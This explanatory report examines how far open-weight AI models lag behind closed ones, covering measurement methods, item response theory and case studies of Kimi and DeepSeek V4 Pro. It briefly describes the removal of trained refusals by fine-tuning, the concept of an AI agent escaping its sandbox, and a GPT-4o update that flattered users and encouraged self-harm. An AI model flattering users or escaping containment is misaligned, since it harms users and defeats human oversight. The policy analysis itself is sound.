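# How fast open-weight AI models gain capability, and what that means for security

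## How open-weight models are tested and how their lag is measured

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The most capable models have so far been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level after a delay of some months, called the lag. The lag matters to businesses choosing between the two kinds, but it matters more for security, because the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and cut off those who abuse it, while nobody can do that once a model has been downloaded and is running on someone else's computer.

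In its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the federal government assess the lag as part of its evidence on open models. Three bodies now measure it with standardised tests: the research organisation Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

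### What a release gives away

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to compute its answer from a prompt. NTIA explains that their values determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file of weights therefore has the model, but may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if each weight is stored in four bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). No consumer graphics card can hold that, so only those who can pay for data-centre hardware can run the largest models.

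People often call open-weight models open source, which is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, asks AI developers to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against that definition and found the data recipe in none of them. Some models are fully open, and Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists Pythia and OLMo among them, mostly as research tools. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

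Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were Chinese and open-weight. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the K3.1 Pro weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM, Alibaba makes Qwen, and DeepSeek names its models after itself. Among American companies, OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Google makes the Gemma family, and Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December 2026.

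Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, modify and resell them. Kimi K3's licence, as Lambert notes, requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that licence restrictions are hard for developers to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

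A developer also cannot take back a release. It can delete the weights from Hugging Face, but the copies already downloaded keep working, and their owners can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If they had found the same behavior in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made people switch to it.

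The same asymmetry applies to safeguards, of which there are two kinds. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are measures a developer runs around a hosted model: input and output filters, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. A developer can release a filter with open weights, but users can leave it off, and they can also train away the refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

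Closed models are vulnerable too, since users trick them with clever prompts and some developers let customers fine-tune them. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can also notice an attack and respond to it.

### What makes a test standardised

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A comparison between models is fair only if the tasks stay fixed, every model gets the same tools and budget, and the scoring rule is set before the results come in.

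The tools matter because many current tests are agentic. The model works in a loop, issuing commands to a computer, reading the results and trying again, and a better loop gives a better score. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran most of these tests with one standard loop for all models. It also capped each model's use of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so a plain token count would mostly measure rereading. CAISI therefore counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. A run with 200,000 tokens of output, a million of new input and ten million of total input counts as 630,000 weighted tokens, which is within the one-million limit for some benchmarks but over the 500,000 limit for another.

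AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used a simpler rule for a set of 70 short hacking tasks, allowing five attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Test settings affect scores. CAISI warns that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its instructions, agent loop and token budget differ. Scores from different laboratories are therefore not directly comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. The choice of benchmarks can also bias a result, so CAISI committed to a full list before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro.

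Even a well-run test can mislead if the model's training data contained the test's tasks or answers, because the score then partly reflects memory. This problem is called contamination. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outsiders need information about the training data to check for overlap, and open-weight developers leave this information out. The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks the evaluator keeps private. CAISI built one called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored on test cases it cannot see.

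A model's results can differ greatly between public and private tasks. On DeepSWE, a commonly used coding benchmark, Amazon measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9% and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. On a held-out set of coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. Contamination might explain the reversal, but Kimi may also just be worse at the kind of coding Amazon does. Amazon was also launching a competing open-weight model, which outscored all other open-weight models on the held-out set.

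Too little elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation is the work an evaluator puts into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out all a model can do. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the answer format Z.ai recommends, it scored 5–10% lower. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker may be more patient than an evaluator and may retrain the model, so Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight release by what a well-resourced user could get out of it.

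CAISI measured the closed models' abilities using versions that had system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters would not interrupt the work. The public cannot use those versions. The resulting lag therefore reflects what the models can do, and someone with an ordinary account might get much less out of a closed model.

### From a table of results to one number

Evaluators want a single figure for each model, and averaging the scores is a poor way to get it. Old benchmarks become too easy, new ones start out too hard, and few models have taken all of them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

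$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - \delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above.

Suppose three models each try three tasks a hundred times. The invented numbers of successes are these:

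| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73 | 27 | 5 |
| Model B | 88 | 50 | 12 |
| Model C | 95 | 73 | 27 |

Each model's ability can be calculated from its odds of success, which are its successes divided by its failures. According to the formula, the natural logarithm of the odds equals θ − δ, the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. On Task 1, Model A's odds are 73 to 27, whose logarithm is about 1, and Model B's are 88 to 12, whose logarithm is about 2. Both models faced the same difficulty, so it cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other, and B's ability is one unit higher than A's. On Task 2, the logarithms are −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so C's ability is one unit higher than B's. Only the differences are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary. If A's ability is set at 0, B's is 1 and C's is 2, and the tasks have difficulties of −1,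 1 and 3.

If Model C's result on Task 1 were missing, its ability would still come out as 2, because Tasks 2 and 3 tie it to the other models. Similarly, an evaluator can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 that never took the same test, provided other models link the two. Real tables are messier, often with only a single pass or fail in each cell, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table. A task that every model solves, or that no model solves, adds nothing to the comparison.

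CAISI uses this one-parameter model, scaled so that 400 points represent a tenfold change in the odds, because it is simple and predicts results well. The model assumes that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, some questions separated models about ten times as sharply as others. Those benchmarks measure refusals and truthfulness, so the result may not apply to coding or hacking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the basis for Epoch AI's index, avoids the assumption by giving each benchmark its own slope α. The expected score is then σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty.

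The small number of models is a harder problem. AI evaluations have thousands of questions but few models to test, whereas exams for people have perhaps a hundred questions and thousands of candidates. CAISI's overall scale is based on 35 models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions. They found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread, so small differences on such a scale are not very trustworthy. A single score also cannot show that a model is strong at code but weak with images, a pattern Ho and colleagues found in several Claude models.

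### Months behind and points behind

When every model is scored on one scale, the distance between open and closed models can be expressed in two ways. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. The lag is the time since closed models first reached the open-weight model's current score. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, as a hypothetical year shows. The columns give the frontier, defined here as the best score of any released closed model, in a fast and a slow version of that year.

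| Date | Fast frontier | Slow frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 120 |
| 1 April | 110 | 120 |
| 1 July | 120 | 120 |
| 1 October | 130 | 130 |

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model on 1 October that scores 120, when the best closed model scores 130. If closed models improved quickly that year and first reached 120 on 1 July, the lag is three months. If they improved slowly and first reached it on 1 January, the lag is nine months, although the score gap is still 10 points. The lag is roughly the score gap divided by the speed at which closed models improve. A longer lag can therefore mean that closed models have slowed down and open-weight models haven't narrowed the score gap. A sudden leap by a closed model widens the score gap at once but doesn't change the lag that day.

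A one-point difference in score can also change the lag substantially. If the open-weight model had scored 121, the first closed model to match it would have been the 1 October model, and the lag would have dropped to zero in both columns. Real scores have margins of error, so evaluators avoid relying on exact matches. CAISI draws a trend line through the frontier models, and AISI looks for an earlier closed model with comparable results.

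*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by matching scores exactly on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. Both lags count only released models, and Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's estimates, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its own index.

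### What the lag means for containment and risk

AISI describes the lag as a preparation window, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. The window depends on someone restricting access to the closed model in the meantime. Capability containment means keeping a dangerous ability out of general reach by controlling who may use the models that have it. Open-weight developers can also do this temporarily. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners and published the weights later.

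Agent containment is separate from capability containment and means keeping a running AI system inside its assigned computing environment. If a model in a sealed test machine gets onto the open internet, agent containment has failed, even if only a handful of approved people may use that model. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is expert at breaking into networks, capability containment has ended, even though no running copy has escaped. Better isolation of test machines would help only in the first case.

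The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the idea to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a method in February 2024, when critics were warning that open models would help people make bioweapons and disinformation. They start with a specific threat and assess how large it is and how well existing defences work without open models. They then assess what the open model adds and how hard that addition is to defend against. When they applied this method to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, they found that most had not compared open models with closed models or a web search.

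NTIA also based its 2024 report on marginal risk, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time or ruling out restrictions later. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

The measure has known weaknesses. NTIA conceded that researchers mostly study models already released, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after it can no longer be withheld. It also warned against using the measure to justify releasing an unsafe model because equally unsafe ones exist. Tse and colleagues note that each release may add little to the one before, while a series of releases adds a lot.

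Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because what a release adds depends on who uses it. If an open-weight model matches a closed one from six months earlier, it adds nothing for customers the closed model's developer would have served, but it may add the whole capability for people whom that developer has banned or whose requests its filters would have blocked.

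## Epoch's index: the lag in general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it looked at the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The four-month estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. With a stricter definition, the lag is six months on the same data.

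Both studies use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies Ho and colleagues' method to many benchmarks to give each model one score for general ability. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later. The research organisation METR times people on tasks to estimate how long a task an AI model can manage. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length. If the relation still held in 2026, a model 8 points ahead could manage tasks about three times as long.

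### How the four months arise

In their May 2026 study, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. They took the highest-scoring open-weight model already released by that day, then found the latest date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured, and the published figure is the average over all the days.

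Edwards and Emberson needed a test of significance because ECI scores are estimates, and a model's score depends on which benchmarks it was tested on. They used bootstrap resampling to measure how much the scores vary with that selection. They drew benchmark results at random from the full set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some results appeared more than once in the new dataset and others not at all. They then recalculated every model's score from that dataset and repeated the procedure many times. If an open-weight model did badly on one benchmark, its score rises in the resamples that leave that result out.

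They compared the open-weight model with each older record holder within the same resample. A resample may shift many models up or down together, and comparing within it cancels that shared shift. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. For example, if it beats an older closed model in 6 resamples out of 100, it has caught up by this rule, even though the closed model won the other 94.

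The October 2025 study made a similar allowance for small differences. In Epoch AI's example, DeepSeek-V2 counts as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The 5% rule resolves every doubt in favour of the open-weight model. An open-weight model with few benchmark results has a wide margin of error, so under this rule it is more likely to count as having caught up with recent rivals, and its lag tends to look shorter.

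Epoch AI also reports that the average lag rises from four months to six without the allowance, when the open-weight model's best estimate must be strictly higher than the closed model's. Closed models that scored slightly higher no longer count as matched, so the lag is measured from an earlier record holder that the open-weight model beats.

### One model's lag, worked through

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it was the best open-weight model for the rest of the study period. The table lists it with the closed models that held the record when the top score was near its level and those that held it later. The May scores come from the lag study, and the September scores come from a later Epoch AI analysis of data as of 1 September 2026.

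| Model | Released | Score in May | Score in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 150.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 156.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 | 154.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 158.55 |
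| **Kimi K2.6** (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 151.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 161.71 |

On the May scores, Kimi K2.6 ranks above GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 Pro held the record until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so under the strict rule Kimi was five months behind at its release and more than six months behind by 28 May. Counting from the release of GPT-5 Pro instead would add six weeks to the lag. Kimi also falls between these two record holders on the September scores.

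Kimi also outscored some closed models released after Gemini 3 Pro, including Claude Opus 4.5 (149.89) and Gemini 3 Flash (150.94). These models don't affect the calculation because they never held the record. Against Anthropic's models alone, Kimi's lag at release would have been only two and a half months, since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first Anthropic model to outscore it.

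The lag under the 5% rule cannot be recalculated exactly because the published table omits the individual resamples. But it can take only a few values, since it is measured from the release of a record-holding model. If Kimi beat Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of resamples but not GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag on release day was a little over four months. If it also beat GPT-5.2 Pro that often, but not GPT-5.3 Codex, the lag was two and a half months.

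The score gap needs no such rule. When Kimi came out, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap grew to 7.8 points while the lag grew by three days.

### From points to months

Dividing the score gap by the rate at which closed models improve gives a second estimate of the lag. To measure that rate, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the thirteen record holders from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All of them are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without this ability. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the change of pace in April 2024 and found a rise of about 15 points a year after it, so the recent rate doesn't depend much on where the line starts.

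The following calculation is the author's and not Epoch AI's:

$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{8 \text{ points}}{14 \text{ points per year}} \approx 0.57 \text{ years} \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

With the 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, the result is between six and nine and a half months.

Most of the difference between seven months and four comes from the 5% rule. Closed models gain about 4.7 points in four months at this speed, so the rule in effect ignores about 3 points of the 8-point gap. The strict version of the lag makes no such allowance and gives six months. The remaining month probably comes from using a line instead of the actual record. The record stays flat between releases and then jumps, while the line keeps rising, so the line tends to reach a given score earlier. It passed Kimi K2.6's level in about September 2025, two months before Gemini 3 Pro.

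Six or seven months is the better estimate of the typical lag. But someone who has to fix software before an ability becomes freely available should plan on having four months or less, since an open-weight model may have caught up by then.

### Whether the gap has widened

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), described the gap in June as slightly wider than in the October study. The evidence for that is thin. October's headline figure of three months was rounded. The method note gives a gap of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a score gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14), and both of the 2026 results fall inside those intervals.

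The two studies also averaged differently. In October, Epoch AI measured how long after closed models open-weight models reached each score level, then averaged over the levels. The May figure is an average of the lag on each day. A long wait for the next open-weight release therefore adds many days with a large lag to the May average, but it affects only the few levels in the October average that the next release reaches.

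The scores also changed between October and May. In October, Epoch AI scored different settings of the same model separately, while the May table has one score per model. The closed model o3 went from 144.2 at its highest setting to 147.3, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) went from 139.6 to 142.2. The two scores rose by similar amounts, but after revisions this large, a one-point change in the average gap does not mean much.

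Coverage was another weakness in October. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and several recent open-weight models had fewer. Epoch AI warned that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was, and expected gpt-oss-120b to score higher than DeepSeek-R1 once it had enough results. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had a score of 140.8, slightly below DeepSeek-R1. The warning was still right, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released in July 2025, had a score of 145.8.

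The gap also varied during the almost three years that the average covers. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. Closed models regained the lead seven weeks later, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

### Why the true gap may be larger

Epoch AI says its May figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A plausible explanation is that their developers tune them harder to the public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, is two or eight months behind, depending on the tests. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which limits the distortion when developers report only their best results. Neither step helps if a model has been trained for a widely used public test. At 14 points a year, each point of inflation in an open-weight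 model's score makes the lag look a little under a month shorter.

The other reason is that closed laboratories withhold some of their most capable models, for safety or business reasons, and the index can only rank models with enough public results. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, is in the May table as an unreleased system without a score. Leaving such systems out makes sense for measuring what the public can use. The omission matters more for the preparation window, because a laboratory may give defenders a model that it withholds from everyone else, and their head start then begins before the model appears in the index.

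Missing scores for open-weight models would have the opposite effect, but they seem to have made no difference in May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out during the study period and had no score at the time. In the September data it scored 149.2, lower than Kimi K2.6.

Later revisions to the scores widened the gap. Averaging the daily gap over the same 148 days gives 8.1 points with the published May scores, in agreement with Epoch AI's estimate of 8, and 9.2 points with the September scores. The increase is mainly because GPT-5.5 Pro gained more than 2 points and Kimi K2.6 lost half a point. (Both averages are the author's calculations.) The new average is still within the published interval of 7 to 11, but the change suggests that the interval is more useful to remember than the single estimate.

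The lag also varies by type of task. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind on its separate hacking index.

### Autumn 2026

The latest open-weight score available to compare with the closed models of autumn 2026 is Kimi K3's. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.3 in its data of 1 September (90% interval 154.7 to 159.7), the highest of any open-weight model. The best closed model in those data, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about 5 points higher. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI put the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, almost 17 points above Kimi K3.

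Closed models passed Kimi K3's level about eight months before Fable 5.2 came out, since GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, already scores higher than K3. Dividing 17 points by 14 points a year would give a lag of more than fourteen months, which is clearly wrong because closed models sped up. They gained more than 11 points between June and November, while the trend line implied a score of about 168 by November. Fable 5.2 is right at the upper edge of the range Epoch AI had predicted for the next record.

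Even eight months probably overstates the lag, because the comparison is between a summer model and a November one. The September data predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. Using the Artificial Analysis index, Raschka put that model only about three months behind in early December.

The scores of 157 and 174 may not be on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* still sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI recalculates all the other scores together whenever new models or results come in. Between May and September, this shifted the scores of several leading models by about 2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.0 points and, as a result, its place among the record holders.

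The fitting procedure may have changed too. The May and September analyses both used bootstrap resampling, while the methodology page describes a Bayesian fit, which starts from loose assumptions about every model's ability and updates them with the benchmark results. It is unclear from the page whether the November score came from the Bayesian fit. Shifts as large as those between May and September would not explain a 17-point gap, but they are a reason not to quote the gap to the decimal.

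### Who can run the models

Few people have the data-centre hardware that the best open-weight models need. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI therefore asked how long it takes until a model as good as the frontier fits on a single gaming graphics card. They considered Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, and found a lag of 6 to 12 months.

Epoch first estimated the largest model that would fit on the graphics card, which has about 30 gibibytes of memory. With weights compressed to four bits, a model takes up roughly 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus about 9 gibibytes for the text it is working on and for the software. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. On each of four measures, Epoch then drew one trend line through the best open models under that limit and another through the frontier models, and took the average distance between the lines.

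| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers. This fits Epoch AI's caution that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The small models were also improving faster than the frontier on LM Arena, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with the frontier's 80.

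For hacking, the more serious limit is memory. Somala and Emberson assumed that the model keeps about 8,000 tokens of text in memory. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for a single answer, which would take up 15 gibibytes instead of 6.6. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits would shrink from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. A hacking agent that has to keep a long series of commands and results in memory would face this problem constantly, although there are ways to compress the stored text.

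The finding is more than a year old, and newer scores suggest a lag at the upper end of the range or above it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model released in April 2026, scores 145.0 in the September data. o3 was the first closed model to pass that level, twelve months earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month as Qwen, scores 142.4, which OpenAI's o1 reached more than fifteen months earlier. These comparisons match single scores exactly, a stricter method than comparing trend lines, so they don't prove that small models have fallen further behind.

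Kimi K3, at the other end of the range, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At 0.54 bytes per parameter, its weights alone would fill 48 of the gaming cards, which would have cost up to $120,000 at the 2025 price. A hobbyist could not afford that, but it is cheap for a state or a well-funded criminal group, and anyone else with enough money can rent the hardware. These users face the lag that Epoch AI measures for the best open-weight models. Someone with a single gaming card has to wait longer, about a year on the evidence from 2026, but can then run a comparably capable model at home without a hosting company.

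## DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 24 April 2026. By DeepSeek's published scores, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models released roughly two months earlier. A week later, CAISI published an evaluation that put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two estimates differ by about six months, which is more than the average lag of four months that Epoch AI found for early 2026.

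### What DeepSeek measured

The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates a longer lag of three to six months on reasoning tests. On those tests, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The report compares V4 Pro with three closed models on 22 benchmarks. V4 Pro came first on three, all in programming or mathematics. It scored 80.6% on the software repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model works through a command line, it scored 67.9%, between Opus 4.6 (65.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.1%). Taken alone, these results suggest that V4 Pro was about two months behind.

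Even DeepSeek's internal evaluation of V4 Pro as an agent showed a longer lag than the company's public benchmark results did. The model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "approaches the level of Opus 4.5", which Anthropic had released five months before V4 Pro.

### How CAISI tested it

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had fixed the list in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. Two were held-out: CAISI's own PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation doesn't publish the semi-private puzzles, but a few outside parties may have seen them.

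CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented data-centre hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check the installation, it repeated GPQA-Diamond, one of the tests in DeepSeek's report. CAISI got 90%, and DeepSeek had reported 90.1%.

The table gives CAISI's scores for V4 Pro, for Opus 4.6 and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day before V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
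|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held-out) | rewriting programs | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
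| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and was a point behind on GPQA-Diamond. It was far behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The 34-point difference from GPT-5.5 on PortBench is well outside the margins of error that CAISI later published (5.4 points for V4 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.5). The 6-point difference from GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond also exceeds the margins for that test (2.1 and 1.5 points).

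The hacking score of 32% is partly an estimate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles and used item response theory to infer how it would have done on the rest.

### From points to odds

On CAISI's overall scale, V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 Pro is

$$10^{(1260-800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

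If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of solving it are 14 to 1, which means it would succeed about 93% of the time. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time. CAISI and DeepSeek contradict each other most directly here, because two models at the same level would both succeed half the time. The 95% margins of error are less than 30 points for each of the three models, far too small to explain the difference.

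Fourteen to one may seem too much for the scores in the table. On PortBench, for instance, 78% against 44% is a ratio of only about 4.5 in the odds. The reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and V4 Pro solves 98% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones. Its score is 50%. A model with 14 times better odds on every task solves almost all the easy ones, 93% of the medium ones and 22% of the hard ones, for a score of 72%. Most of its advantage disappears in the average, because both models solve nearly all the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones. (The numbers are invented.)

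The ratio is also an average over very different subjects. V4 Pro nearly equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but in hacking it scored an estimated 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. A security team would learn more from the hacking score than from the overall 800 points.

### Public tests and private tests

An independent comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, found the same split on a larger scale. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart. They then measured how long open-weight models took to reach each level after a closed model first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, reached several new levels. DeepSeek-R1 reached some of them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Based on about 110 such intervals, the lag was 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks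 and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

Those figures closely match the dispute over V4 Pro, but secrecy may not be the only cause. The private and public benchmarks test different things, and all three reasoning benchmarks, where the lag was longest, are private. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the ARC puzzles pass through the closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. Either kind of exposure could have helped closed models and made the lag look longer than it is.

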